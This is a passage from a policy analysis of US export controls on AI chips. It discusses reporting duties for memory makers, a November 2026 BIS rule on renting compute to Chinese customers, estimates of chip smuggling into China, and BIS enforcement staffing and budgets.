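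The rules' effect on business outside AI depends on the component. HBM has few uses outside AI, so a reporting duty would rarely involve other industries. But a regulator that wanted to know why HBM output had fallen would need data on the whole memory business, including customers with no connection to AI.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. A memory maker's order book shows how many chips Nvidia, Google and AMD plan to build and what each pays, information their competitors would value. The US government also has a financial interest, because it arranged to receive 25 percent of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. IFP's questions limit the risk because each memory maker could answer them with a few totals, without naming customers. A full audit would require much more information, including deliveries to each packager.

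Memory makers, like foundries, often do not know who will run the finished chips, so even an honest report on their own customers may not identify the final users.

Finally, new controls on components would not affect existing chips, which already have their memory. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's statement that 660,000 was about 3 percent of the stock. Many of these chips are in countries where Chinese companies can rent them.

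### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Until November 2026, American export rules did not cover this kind of rental. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a company in Beijing even though it could not ship them there.

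The new rule controls rental mainly by requiring suppliers to have a licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also covers customers from other countries under an American arms embargo. Its limit is 12 million TPP, or about 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule leaves out HBM sold separately because memory alone provides no computing power to rent.

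The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that keep serving them without a licence may face restrictions on future exports, a serious threat to a business that has to buy each new generation of chips.

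BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption covers a large, ordinary use of AI chips, but to apply it BIS must know what customers do with the hardware as well as how much they rent.

A data centre operator is much better placed than a memory maker to know this. It has a contract with the customer, bills them and can see how many chips they use. But it also earns money from that customer, and a front company can hide its Chinese owner from an operator as well as from a foundry. The rule requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, with measures including import restrictions.

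Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement. The details may still change, because companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises them to address the 12 million threshold and how BIS adds data centres together.

### How well controls on finished chips have held

Smugglers have moved large numbers of finished chips despite the controls. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao, in the biggest known criminal case. They allege that he conspired with two of the three people charged in March to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).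 According to Epoch AI, the March indictment concerned $2.5 billion of servers and specified that $510 million worth had reached China in April and May 2025. In a separate case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

These are mostly allegations, and prosecutors find only some of the trade. Three groups have estimated the trade's total size, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) covers only 2024 and counts chips of any model. The other two groups convert chips into H100-equivalents.

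| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as cited by Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate partly follows CNAS's method, and ChinaTalk's starts from CNAS's 2024 figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

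Epoch AI also added up the chips in the public allegations and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About 141,000 came from the servers in the March indictment and 111,000 from chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI treated these as separate because the front company in the indictment did not appear to be Megaspeed. But the December charges connect Megaspeed to two of the same defendants, so the total may count some chips twice.

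Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs offices can also classify or date the same shipment differently.

If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. That is a serious failure of the controls, but they still held back much of the demand. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which match H100s in arithmetic speed. Those orders, placed within a few weeks, amounted to three times the computing power that smugglers had probably delivered in two years.

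### Staff and money for enforcement

Kessler testified to Congress in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million, with 25 officials overseas. He asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas.

BIS has imposed much larger penalties with its existing staff. They rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 they had reached twice the 2025 figure. But the settlements that Kessler named involved chipmaking machines, chip-design software, and microelectronics and car software. His only example involving AI chips was the March indictment. A front company that exists only to buy servers has much less to lose from a fine than a company such as Applied Materials, which agreed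 to pay $252 million and has assets and a reputation to protect.

Congress has been slow to provide the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million and 830 positions for the whole agency for 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Congress approved $235 million, and BIS then requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

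More money will help only if BIS knows which staff it needs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted agency-wide planning in 2016. BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but much of the recent funding went to controls on Russia and a new office for the security of communications technology.

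Overseeing component suppliers would take fewer investigators than overseeing finished chips would, but more engineers. If TSMC and the three large memory makers reported quarterly, officials would have 16 reports a year to read, which would be far less work than tracing hundreds of thousands of chips through resellers. But the officials would have to understand wafer allocation and packaging yields well enough to notice an incomplete answer. Kessler's budget includes a request for 38 more positions for engineers and technical experts in the unit that handles licences.
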